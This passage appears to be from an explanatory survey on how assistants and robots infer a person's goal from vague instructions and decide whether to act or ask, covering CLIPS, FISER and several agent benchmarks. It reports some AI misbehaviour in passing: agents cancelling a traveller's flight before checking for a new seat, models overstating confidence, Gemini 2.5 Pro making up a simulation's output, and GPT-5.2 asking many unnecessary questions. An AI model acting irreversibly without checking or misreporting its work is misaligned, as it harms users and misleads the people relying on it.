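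The simulated person chooses words by weighing the chance that the robot will understand against the number of descriptions needed. But the formula assumes that the robot already knows the person's goal, which the robot actually has to guess. As a result, the simulated person sometimes says too little, and Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge that some level 3 requests can't be resolved from the evidence.

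The second version of the benchmark was meant to reduce this problem. It has 116,146 episodes and 25 types of goal, and every request is to bring an object. In the first version, a person packing a picnic might stop after handling only fruit and then want a drink, with nothing to show whether it should be milk or juice. In the new version, the stopping point is chosen so that the earlier actions help predict what comes next.

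### Inferring the subgoal, then the task, then the plan

In 2024, Wan and colleagues proposed a method for such requests called FISER, short for "Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning". In its fullest form it has three steps. With *u* for the instruction, *h* for the history (here the person's actions) and *s* for the state of the room, they are:

1. (u, h, s) → p, the part of the overall goal that the person wants help with.
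2. (u, p, s) → g′, the robot's task, such as handing over a particular book.
3. (g′, p, s) → a plan, which is to go to the sofa, pick up the book, go to the person and hand it over.

The robot's task *g′* is the inferred intention. The first step is optional, and without it the method infers *g′* directly from *u*, *h* and *s*.

One example in Wan and colleagues' prompts shows why the robot needs both the words and the actions. The person takes a document from a cabinet, puts it in a box on the sofa and says, "Please give me the dusty one." The room is full of dusty things, including a bed and several boxes. The actions suggest that the person wants another document, and only one of the two documents on the sofa is dusty.

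Wan and colleagues tried the method in two ways. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, to answer the questions in order before acting. They also trained a tiny language model, with about 5 million parameters, from scratch on the benchmark. The tiny model received the room as structured data instead of a long description. The robot had one attempt at each request.

| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, inferring the task | Small model | Small model, inferring the task | Small model, inferring the subgoal and task |
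|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 72% | 80% | 78% | 89% | 72% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 36% | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 18% | 36% | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% | 51% |

On level 2, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16% to 36%. The intention step accounts for 11 of those 20 points. The other nine came from additions to the prompt that Wan and colleagues tested first, including a list of the 25 goals and a worked example. GPT-4 Turbo still scored far below people and the small trained model.

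Asking the small model for the subgoal as well made no difference on levels 2 and 3, helped on level 4, and lowered the success rate by 17 points on level 1. A request for the only book on the sofa already contains everything the robot needs, and guessing at the larger plan adds a chance of error.

### Why separate training worked better

Wan and colleagues trained the small model in two ways. In end-to-end training, a single network learns to infer the task and act on it, and mistakes in the final actions also change the layers that infer the task. In separate training, one network learns to infer the task while another, always given the correct task, learns to carry it out. The two are joined only for testing.

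Separate training did better on level 1 (89% against 74%) and level 3 (52% against 47%). Wan and colleagues explain that inferring the task and planning need different information. To infer the task, the network has to relate the person's actions and words to categories of objects, whereas planning needs details such as whether the refrigerator is closed. If correcting a missed "open refrigerator" step also adjusts the layers that infer intentions, those layers can get worse at inferring intentions even when they had inferred the right one.

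This explanation fits the accuracy of the intermediate guesses, though the differences are small. On level 1, the separately trained inference network picked the right object 93% of the time, against 88% for the end-to-end version. That difference is too small to explain the 15-point gap in success rate, so the planning half must have benefited too, perhaps because it learned only from correct tasks. The inference network also went through the training data 40 times, twice as often as the end-to-end model.

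On level 2, where the robot has to use the person's actions, the two forms of training performed almost equally well, at 74.0% and 73.7%. A network that went straight from the evidence to the actions reached only 55%. Teaching the model to output the robot's task as an intermediate answer helped there, whether or not the two halves were trained separately.

### What went wrong, and what the small model had learned

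Wan and colleagues sorted the failures in 100 level 2 episodes into three types, which can occur together. In a planning failure, the robot goes to the wrong place, skips a step or tries something impossible. GPT-4 Turbo did this in about a fifth of the episodes. In redundant behavior, the robot hands over an object that is already where it belongs, or one the person has just put down. In an incorrect intention failure, the robot fetches something the person doesn't want.

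In the paper's example of an incorrect intention, GPT-4 Turbo concluded that the person was preparing soup and fetched a radish because "radish is a component of some soups". All the goals in this version of the benchmark consist of moving objects to their places, such as putting leftovers in the refrigerator, so nobody cooks. GPT-4 Turbo had the list of goals in its prompt, so this was a real error, but it came from relying on knowledge of kitchens rather than of this simulator. In an actual kitchen, the guess might be a good one.

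The small model had the opposite advantage, having trained on more than 100,000 episodes produced by the same program as the test. This is the most plausible reason it beat people on level 4, by 51% to 30%. By definition, the evidence in a level 4 episode doesn't settle which object the person wants. If the program's simulated people ask for apples more often than bananas, a model can learn to bring an apple and be right more often than a human newcomer. That pattern is specific to the benchmark, so the model would still need a new person's own history to learn that they prefer bananas.

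Two other results support this reading. A simple hand-written program had full access to the simulator's data and fetched the kind of object the person had just been handling. It scored 64% on level 2, 39% on level 3 and 29% on level 4. People scored almost exactly the same on the last two levels, so following this one regularity is enough to nearly match them there. When Wan and colleagues tested the small model on episodes from the benchmark's first version, with the same types of goal, its success rate fell from 74% to 63% on level 2 and from 52% to 28% on level 3. Part of that fall is due to requests in the first version that nobody could have resolved.

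GPT-4 Turbo's scores are now historical, and current models would need a new test. The benchmark is still in use. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) compares FISER with an approach that enriches the instruction, using 400 episodes divided equally among the four levels and the 25 goals. The equal division is an improvement because two thirds of the benchmark's episodes are at level 2, so a plain average would mostly reflect performance at that level.

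### A test on which language models matched people

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, judged language models more favourably. Their agent, Tomcat, helps a simulated person collect a gem in a small grid of walls, locked doors and colored keys. The person moves, stops and gives an instruction, and Tomcat has to infer which gem the person wants and what help they need.

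For example, a person walks to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" Behind the red door is a yellow door, and behind that is a gem. The correct response is to bring both the red and yellow keys. If the agent follows the instruction literally and brings only the red key, the person can't open the yellow door.

Eight of the 20 scenarios had clear instructions, and twelve had incomplete or ambiguous ones. The 52 human participants, all students with a background in science or engineering, each did ten of the scenarios. Saad and colleagues gave the models two kinds of prompt. The "commonsense" prompt contained the rules and two complete worked scenarios, almost the same information the participants received. The other prompt contained seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and it added extra rules, such as a reminder to infer the desired gem from the person's movements.

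People identified the person's goal 80% of the time. With the commonsense prompt, GPT-4o identified it 50% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 60%. With the worked examples, they reached 85% and 80%. Google's smaller Gemma-3-27B improved from 5% to 30%.

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to the participants when the models had the worked examples. The scores were comparable, but the participants had only two examples and none of the extra rules. With nearly equal information, people scored at least 20 points higher than both models. The sample is also small. GPT-4o's 85% is 17 of 20 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

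The models were much worse at recognizing whether an instruction was clear. With the commonsense prompt, GPT-4o labeled all 20 instructions unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the worked examples, it still labeled five of those eight unclear. A model can evidently find the right goal without being able to tell whether the instruction is clear.

People had trouble too. In one scenario, the person heads toward a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one within reach and one locked behind a blue door. The person is about to get the blue key, so the agent should fetch the red key within reach. Together, the two keys open the way to the gem. Only 56% of participants understood this, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 got it right when given the worked examples.

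GPT-4o matched people here, while GPT-4 Turbo, released only months earlier, reached less than half of people's score on HandMeThat's level 2. GPT-4o was the stronger model, but the differences between the tests probably matter more. The grids contain two to five keys and a handful of doors, and every person in them wants a gem. An agent can work out from the map which doors stand between the person and each gem. HandMeThat has more than 200 objects, and the right answer depends on which kinds of objects the benchmark's designers decided to group together. When Wan and colleagues removed irrelevant objects from the description of the room, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose steeply, reaching just under 85% when only relevant ones remained.

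Tomcat's seven worked examples also cover much of what can happen in a small grid, whereas the single example in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt covered only one of 25 goals. The scoring favoured Tomcat too, because Saad and colleagues graded the inferred goal separately from the plan. On HandMeThat, a robot that interpreted the request correctly but did not open the refrigerator scored zero.

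## Weighing possible goals by probability

The cooking agent, the rewriting step for household robots and FISER all settle on one reading of an instruction, and whatever acts next treats that reading as correct. An assistant can instead keep several possible goals, give each a probability, and change the probabilities as the person acts and speaks. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P(g | u, h, s) ∝ P(g | s) · P(h | g, s) · P(u | g, h, s)

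As before, *g* is the person's goal, *u* the instruction and *s* the state of the environment. Here *h* is only what the person has done so far. The left side, called the posterior, is the probability of a goal given all the evidence. The first factor on the right is how likely the goal was in this setting before the person did or said anything. The second is how likely the person would be to act as they did if they had that goal. The third is how likely they would then be to choose these words. The assistant multiplies the three factors for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products for all the goals, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

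### A book or a coat

Suppose someone who has been putting things in a box says "Pass that from the sofa", as in the HandMeThat benchmark, and a book and a coat are on the sofa. The numbers below are invented.

| | Book | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the past actions | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the words | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Posterior | 0.89 | 0.11 |

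The words are evidence for the book because someone who wanted the only coat in the room would probably name it. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.135, gives the posterior probabilities.

Thinking in odds is often easier. The past actions favour the book by 2 to 1 and the words favour it by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The actions alone would have put the book at 67% and the words alone at 80%. Whether 89% is enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be.

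### How CLIPS calculates the likelihoods

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that does this calculation with real plans and sentences. CLIPS models the person as a cooperative planner. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, and assumes that the person mostly follows it. It can then calculate how likely the person's actions would be if they had that goal.

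For the words, CLIPS assumes that the person picks a few important steps from the joint plan, such as unlocking a door, and turns them into a request. It lists the commands that could result, such as "hand over key 1, where key 1 is blue". A language model then estimates how likely the person's actual sentence would be as a phrasing of each command. If *c* is a command and *π* is the joint plan for a goal, then

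P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π)

where the sum runs over all the commands. The language model never has to guess the goal. It only scores sentences against explicit commands, and the planner does the rest.

The assistant also has to ignore its own behaviour when inferring the person's goal. It has usually been standing still until the person speaks. If it treated its inactivity as part of the joint plan, it would conclude that the person's goal needs no help.

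### Puzzles and place settings

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in a grid of locked doors and colored keys, where the person wants one of four gems. They also wrote 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with 6 to 12 possible goals each. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the person wants three of each.

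They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a "literal listener". The literal listener also used a language model to score the sentence, but it treated every command possible at that moment as equally likely, whatever the person had been doing. For the gem puzzles, they also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and collected answers from 100 people. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms that were chosen.

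| Method | Gems: probability of true goal | Gems: precision / recall | Household: probability of true goal | Household: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| Literal listener (better version) | – | 0.65 / 0.54 | – | 0.64 / 0.70 |
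| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | – | – |

In the gem puzzles, the person's actions alone were barely better than guessing among four gems, but the probability of the true goal rose from 0.55 with words alone to 0.74 with words and actions together. The literal listener did badly when, for example, the person asked for "the red key" and there were three red keys. The other methods that produced full plans took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to reach the goal in the puzzles, and 1.30 to 1.48 times as many in the household.

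CLIPS had some advantages over GPT-4V. It had the exact rules of each simulated world and a planner built for that world, and the simulated person it helped followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. GPT-4V got the rules and the final frame of an animation, but no worked examples. GPT-4V's score is a poor guide to current models, and GPT-4o, given worked examples, later did much better on similar puzzles from Saad and colleagues.

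### What a single reading loses

CLIPS doesn't pick the most likely goal and pursue it. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

a* = argmin Σ P(g | u, h, s) · Q(s, a, g)

*Q* is the estimated cost of reaching goal *g* if the assistant starts with action *a*, and the sum runs over the goals. In one puzzle, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. Only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, and CLIPS opens that one.

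For example, suppose the probability that the person wants the blue gem is 0.6, and the probability that they want the green gem is 0.4. Through the first door, the blue gem is 5 steps away and the green gem is 20. Through the second, the blue gem is 7 steps away and the green gem is 6. The expected number of steps is 11 through the first door and 6.6 through the second. An assistant that had been told only "the person wants the blue gem" would open the first door.

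The uncertainty doesn't always matter. In another puzzle, the person asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one. Three gems remain plausible, but the same yellow key helps with all of them, so CLIPS can fetch it without knowing which gem the person wants.

Passing on only one reading also makes it harder to recover from a mistake. Suppose the person on the sofa errand picks up a coat hanger, which is 20 times as likely if they want the coat as if they want the book. The odds were 8 to 1 for the book and become 20 to 8 for the coat, a probability of 71%. A robot that had received only "fetch the book" has no other goal to switch to. The cooking agent also had no alternative goal after the David Soup error.

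### Completing "Stay away" with a demonstration

Sometimes the evidence from the person's actions is a demonstration. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, worked with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a curved path and says "Stay away". The words don't say from what, and the curve alone could have several explanations. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from behaviour what somebody is trying to achieve.)

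GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and must explain how the paths differ. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, the completed instruction should be "Stay away from the laptop". This comparison stands in for P(h | g, s), because a detour takes effort, so it is unlikely unless the person wanted to avoid something. GPT-5 does not output probabilities. It can return more than one completed instruction, but it returned 1.12 on average.

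Hwang and colleagues tested this with six preferences, each to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's output included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 42% of the time on average, with a one in three chance when the object was missing and a one in two chance when the relation was.

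GPT-4o then selects which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to the completed instruction, and this selection is called the mask. The robot learns a reward model, which scores how well a movement fits an instruction, and training penalizes the model if its score changes when only irrelevant numbers change. Completing the instructions raised the masks' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.670 to 0.783. Masks for instructions that were clear to begin with scored 0.882. The gain came from precision, because GPT-4o had marked too many numbers as relevant when the instruction was vague.

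With clear instructions, an earlier method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do as well as the method with masks. When the instructions were vague and the preferences weren't in the training data, the full method picked the better of two movements 21.4% more often than the earlier method. This second figure is probably somewhat too high, because Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate set of completed instructions. A robot in a home couldn't identify the most accurate set without already knowing what the person meant.

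Another experiment tested the masks on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, but did not test the completion of vague instructions. The gap between the movements the learned model chose and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method.

### Whether the likelihoods can be trusted

In the sofa example, the result depends heavily on the 0.1 for the coat. If a language model had given the coat 0.001, the book's posterior would be 0.999 instead of 0.89, and the assistant would have almost no reason to doubt that the user meant the book.

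In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that the probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on typos and length as well as meaning. Some of this effect should cancel out when an assistant compares the probability of the same sentence under different goals, because a typo makes the sentence less likely under all of them. The researchers' system, REVOIR, avoids the problem by having the model state how well each possible intention fits the conversation.

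CLIPS uses base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, because that training can make their probabilities overconfident. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), a forerunner of CLIPS, used a language model that seemed "reasonably calibrated" for a similar reason. In the gem puzzles, CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings. That is encouraging, but the ratings could be miscalibrated too. The direct test is whether goals given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

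Arithmetic errors in updating probabilities are less of a concern than they used to be. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave language models all the probabilities needed for an update and compared their answers with the exact ones. The models did badly without step-by-step reasoning, but were nearly exact with it on problems that had a simple formula. On harder problems that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation's output, but it came close to the right answer once it could run code. Even with accurate arithmetic, the result will be unreliable if the likelihoods are wrong.

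### People who don't take the best route

The likelihood of the person's actions depends on how well the assistant expects people to plan. CLIPS uses a common formula:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, a, g))

*β* measures how closely the person sticks to the best plan. With *β* = 1, an action that makes the route to a goal two steps longer is about 7.4 times less likely than the best one. With *β* = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times less likely, so the same detour is weak evidence about the person's goal. CLIPS allows for 33 values of *β*, from 1/8 to 32, instead of fixing one in advance. In the puzzles, it also allows for four versions of how heavily each action counts against a plan, in case the person wants the assistant to do more or less than its fair share.

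The formula allows for occasional mistakes, but *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which also uses it, acknowledges that it does not account for systematic departures from the best plan. If someone always takes a longer route out of habit, the assistant may count every trip as further evidence that they want something along that route.

The way people naturally move can easily differ from the movement a robot's formula rates as best. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 12 people were asked to guide a robot arm while keeping a cup close to the table. Under the robot's formula, the best movement was to go straight down and then stay just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot couldn't clearly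 infer the goal from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12.

### Too many goals to list

CLIPS can list every possible goal because there are at most 12, but an instruction like "clean up the old branches" could mean too many things to list. The CLIPS paper acknowledges this limit and suggests proposing a few likely goals and updating their probabilities.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea as an account of how people guess each other's goals. Participants watched someone spell a word by stacking lettered blocks and tried to guess the word. Depending on the blocks, there were 145 to 807 possible English words. The researchers' program proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, then checks whether the moves make sense for each word. When the blocks show "ink", it may propose "pink". If the next move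 puts a T on top of the P, it drops that guess, because someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the P, which they need next.

A version that kept only two guesses at a time matched people's answers better than a calculation over every possible word did. Its overlap with people's answers was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the full calculation and 0.44 between people. But when the first few blocks suggested the wrong word, both the people and the program tended to stick with it for a while.

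Language models can propose goals in less restricted settings. For ambiguous questions, REVOIR's model generates five possible intentions and can keep or drop them during the conversation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a robot that can also change its list of goals as it talks with someone. For each goal, the robot prompts a language model to play a person with that goal and scores a remark by how likely that person would be to make it.

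### When the true goal isn't on the list

A goal that nobody proposes has a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The other goals then get more probability than they should. Suppose the person on the sofa errand wants a cushion, which isn't on the list. Suppose also that their actions and words are together a hundred times less likely under both "book" and "coat" than in the original example. The products are now 0.0012 and 0.00015, but the posteriors are still 0.89 and 0.11, because dividing by the total removes the information that neither goal fits. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of them is correct.

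In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) tested a program that watches something move and infers where it is heading. The program learns from examples how things move towards different destinations. In 200 simulated episodes, they removed the true destination from the list of possible destinations and left three wrong ones. An older method gave one of the wrong destinations a probability of essentially 1 in every episode. WoRD gave one a probability of 0.9 or more in only 3% of episodes, but the probability of its top choice, which was always wrong, still averaged 0.80.

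A system can notice that its list of goals is missing the right one if it keeps proposing new goals. The system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) does this when its uncertainty stays high, and it treats its list as incomplete if a new goal fits better than the best old one. The first rule would have missed the older method's failures in Anschel and Keren's test, because that method wasn't uncertain at all. The second rule works only if the language model happens to propose the right goal.

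Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer *β* together with the goal. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every goal on the list, *β* is low, and the robot should learn little from that behaviour. They tested this by asking people to guide the robot's arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from their body. The robot's possible goals involved distances to the laptop and the table, but not to the person, and *β* was low for every goal, as they had hoped. A low *β* can also mean that the person is clumsy, so it doesn't prove that a goal is missing.

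The method failed when the starting position changed. Some people's paths now also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting it. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, so the robot was less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations.

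## Choosing between acting and asking

An assistant that has given each possible goal a probability still has to decide whether to act on the likeliest one or ask the person first. A clarifying question settles what the person meant before the assistant acts, but it takes up the person's time. Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest interpretation is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong interpretation, and *k* the cost of a question. The assistant should act if

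p · L < k

and ask if p · L is greater than k.

In the example of the book and the coat, the robot had an 11% chance of being wrong about the book, so asking is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than about nine times as bad as the interruption. If the person needs five seconds to answer, the robot should ask only if fetching the wrong thing would waste more than 45 seconds. In most living rooms it would waste less than that, so the robot should bring the book. If the person had told it to throw something out, an 11% chance of error would probably be much too high to act without asking.

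Decision theorists call the benefit of asking the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. If *V* is the expected value of the best action given what the assistant currently believes, a question *q* is worth

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) · V(after that answer) − V(now)

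and the assistant should ask if this exceeds *k*. For the book and the coat it comes to 0.11 · L, provided that the person answers correctly. The longer formula also covers questions that aren't worth asking at any price. In the CLIPS puzzle with the yellow key, asking which gem the person wants has no value yet, because the answer wouldn't change what the assistant fetches.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash use the value-of-information rule in a version of 20 Questions where identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient's disease was worth 10. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, but the best threshold for Gemini fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.10 points. When each question deducted 0.05 points, the rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative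 chosen in hindsight.

It did less well when questions carried a large penalty. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule shouldn't lose points on average, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

### Announcing an assumption, or starting with what can be undone

An assistant can also say "I'll bring you the book" and set off. This is less trouble than a question, because the person has to respond only if the assumption is wrong, but they may not notice in time. Suppose an announcement costs a tenth as much as a question, and the person catches three quarters of the mistakes before they do any harm. With the same 11% chance of error, the expected costs, measured in questions, are:

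| Cost of a mistake | Act silently | Announce and act | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 questions | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 100 questions | 11.1 | 2.9 | 1 |

Announcing an action while taking it is the least burdensome option until a mistake is about 32 times as bad as having to answer a question. These figures are invented and assume that somebody is paying attention, so for an agent that works overnight, announcing is little better than acting silently.

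Another option is to do the reversible part first. An agent told to clean up old branches can list the ones it would delete, which does no harm and gives the person something specific to approve. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook the traveller in a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check for a suitable seat before it cancels the flight. Leading models cancelled first, found no seat, and left the traveller without a flight.

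### Estimating the chance of being wrong

The rule needs a value for *p*. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes four ways to get one. The most direct is to have the model interpret the same instruction several times and count the disagreements. If eight samples out of ten say "book" and two say "coat", *p* is about 0.2. Ten samples take ten times as much computation at every step, and all ten can share the same wrong assumption. A system can also use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but many commercial services don't reveal them. A separate model can learn to predict errors, but it needs labelled examples. The least demanding method is to ask the model how confident it is.

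A single confidence score combines uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about the action. Suppose a shopping agent is unsure which shirt to buy. If the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, the agent should search more carefully, but if the user never gave a size, it should ask. Matsnev has the model report the two separately. The model rates request uncertainty as 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask.

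Matsnev tested this with five models on a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks. Compared with a single confidence figure, the separate report raised the average F1 score for asking at the right times from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household and from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop. These improvements are large, but the baseline was weak, since an agent that always asked would have scored 0.67 with half of the tasks underspecified. GPT-5.1 chose correctly whether to ask in 76% of the household tasks but only 44% of the shopping tasks, where choosing at random would average 50%.

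GPT-5.1's stated confidence was also higher than its actual success rate on all five of Matsnev's benchmarks. Under the decision rule, an agent with a stated confidence of 95% will ask only if a mistake is more than 20 times as bad as asking a question. If it is actually right 60% of the time, it should ask once a mistake is more than 2.5 times as bad.

### Choosing the question

When there are several questions it could ask, an assistant can compare their expected information gain. This is how much the answer would reduce the entropy of the goal *G* on average:

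IG(q) = H(G) − Σ P(a | q) · H(G | q, a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*.

Without an earlier command, "one more" had four equally likely meanings in the cooking game, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and two of the four were about chopping. Either answer to "Do you want something chopped?" leaves two equally likely meanings, so the question gains 1 bit. "Do you mean a tomato?" identifies the meaning a quarter of the time, but otherwise leaves three meanings, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Its expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. "Could you say more?" gains nothing if the player just repeats "one more".

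Information gain doesn't measure the stakes. An agent cleaning up branches might learn one bit by asking whether to go in alphabetical order and another by asking whether it may delete unmerged work, but only the second answer could prevent the loss of work someone needs. Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), therefore scores a question by its effect on the decision. An agent has to submit a plan when only another person knows some of the facts, and a program calculates how much each missing fact matters to the plan.

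### How well agents choose

IN3, an early test presented in *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), contains vague tasks such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city", each with a list of the missing details and ratings of their importance. In a trial on ten tasks, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a task was vague in nine cases. Sixteen of its 24 questions were about details that people had marked as necessary, compared with 7 of Llama 2's 23.

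Qian and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-Interact, on conversations between two copies of GPT-4, one of which played the user. They report that it judged vagueness correctly in more than 85% of tasks and recovered more than 70% of the most important missing details. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have been right 88% of the time.

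LHAW, the benchmark that deletes information from long tasks, measures how much asking helps. In one set of runs, Pu and colleagues let the agents question a simulated user who knew the deleted information. The table shows how often the agents completed a task in at least one of three attempts, across 100 tasks that involve many software tools.

| Model | Full instruction | Information deleted | Deleted, but able to ask | Attempts with a question | Points gained per question |
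|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The models succeeded about half as often when information was deleted from the instructions, and most of them recovered more than half of that loss by asking. The loss is larger than an ordinary omission would cause because of how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that the top three models in the table could do with full instructions, and they chose half of the altered tasks because every trial without the missing information had failed. Asking added only 4 to 7 points in a set of simulated office tasks, which the models often failed anyway.

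GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues used another model to review the questions, and it rated GPT-5.2's requests for clarification as unnecessary in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. The most common fault in all the models was combining several questions into one. Poor questions probably explain part of the remaining loss, and models also sometimes fail to use an answer they have received.

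A further experiment shows how quickly the benefit of extra questions shrinks. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, that the user was waiting to help, or nothing about the user's availability. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. When told nothing, it asked 186 and gained 23.3, and with the waiting user it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.11 points per extra question, but going from 186 to 266 added only about 0.03. Sonnet also chose fairly sensibly when to ask. It asked about once per attempt when the missing information was critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when the information was easy to infer and the user was busy.

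Every task in LHAW has something missing, so an agent that always asks isn't penalized. AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a tool that fails. The agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, either by refusing or by asking. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

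Liu and colleagues tested 17 models for AgentAbstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%, though newer models have since replaced both. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59% of the tasks they shouldn't have carried out. They handled 67% of task pairs correctly when the tools were inadequate, 51% when a parameter was missing, and 39% when the requested action was ambiguous.

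Agents held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing files, bookings or other data, and on 61.8% of tasks that only required a report, even though under the decision rule they should hold back more readily when a wrong action would change something. Being better at acting didn't help them hold back, as models that completed one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. Later versions of Claude and Gemini improved mainly by holding back more often when they should, while later versions of GPT-5 got better at acting and worse at holding back.

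### Why models guess

Models often act without asking partly because of how developers train them. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same message, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *STaR-GATE* (2024) points out that this rewards responses that are useful immediately, without further information from the user, and cites evidence that models trained this way ask fewer follow-up questions. If a user asks for a flight to London, a rater comparing a complete itinerary with "Which day?" can see that the itinerary is useful, but can't see the better itinerary that the question would have led to.

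*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes having raters judge a clarifying question by the response it leads to. They answer the model's question, read the response that follows, and then compare it with the direct answer. If both are equally good, the direct answer is ranked higher, so the model isn't rewarded for an unnecessary question.

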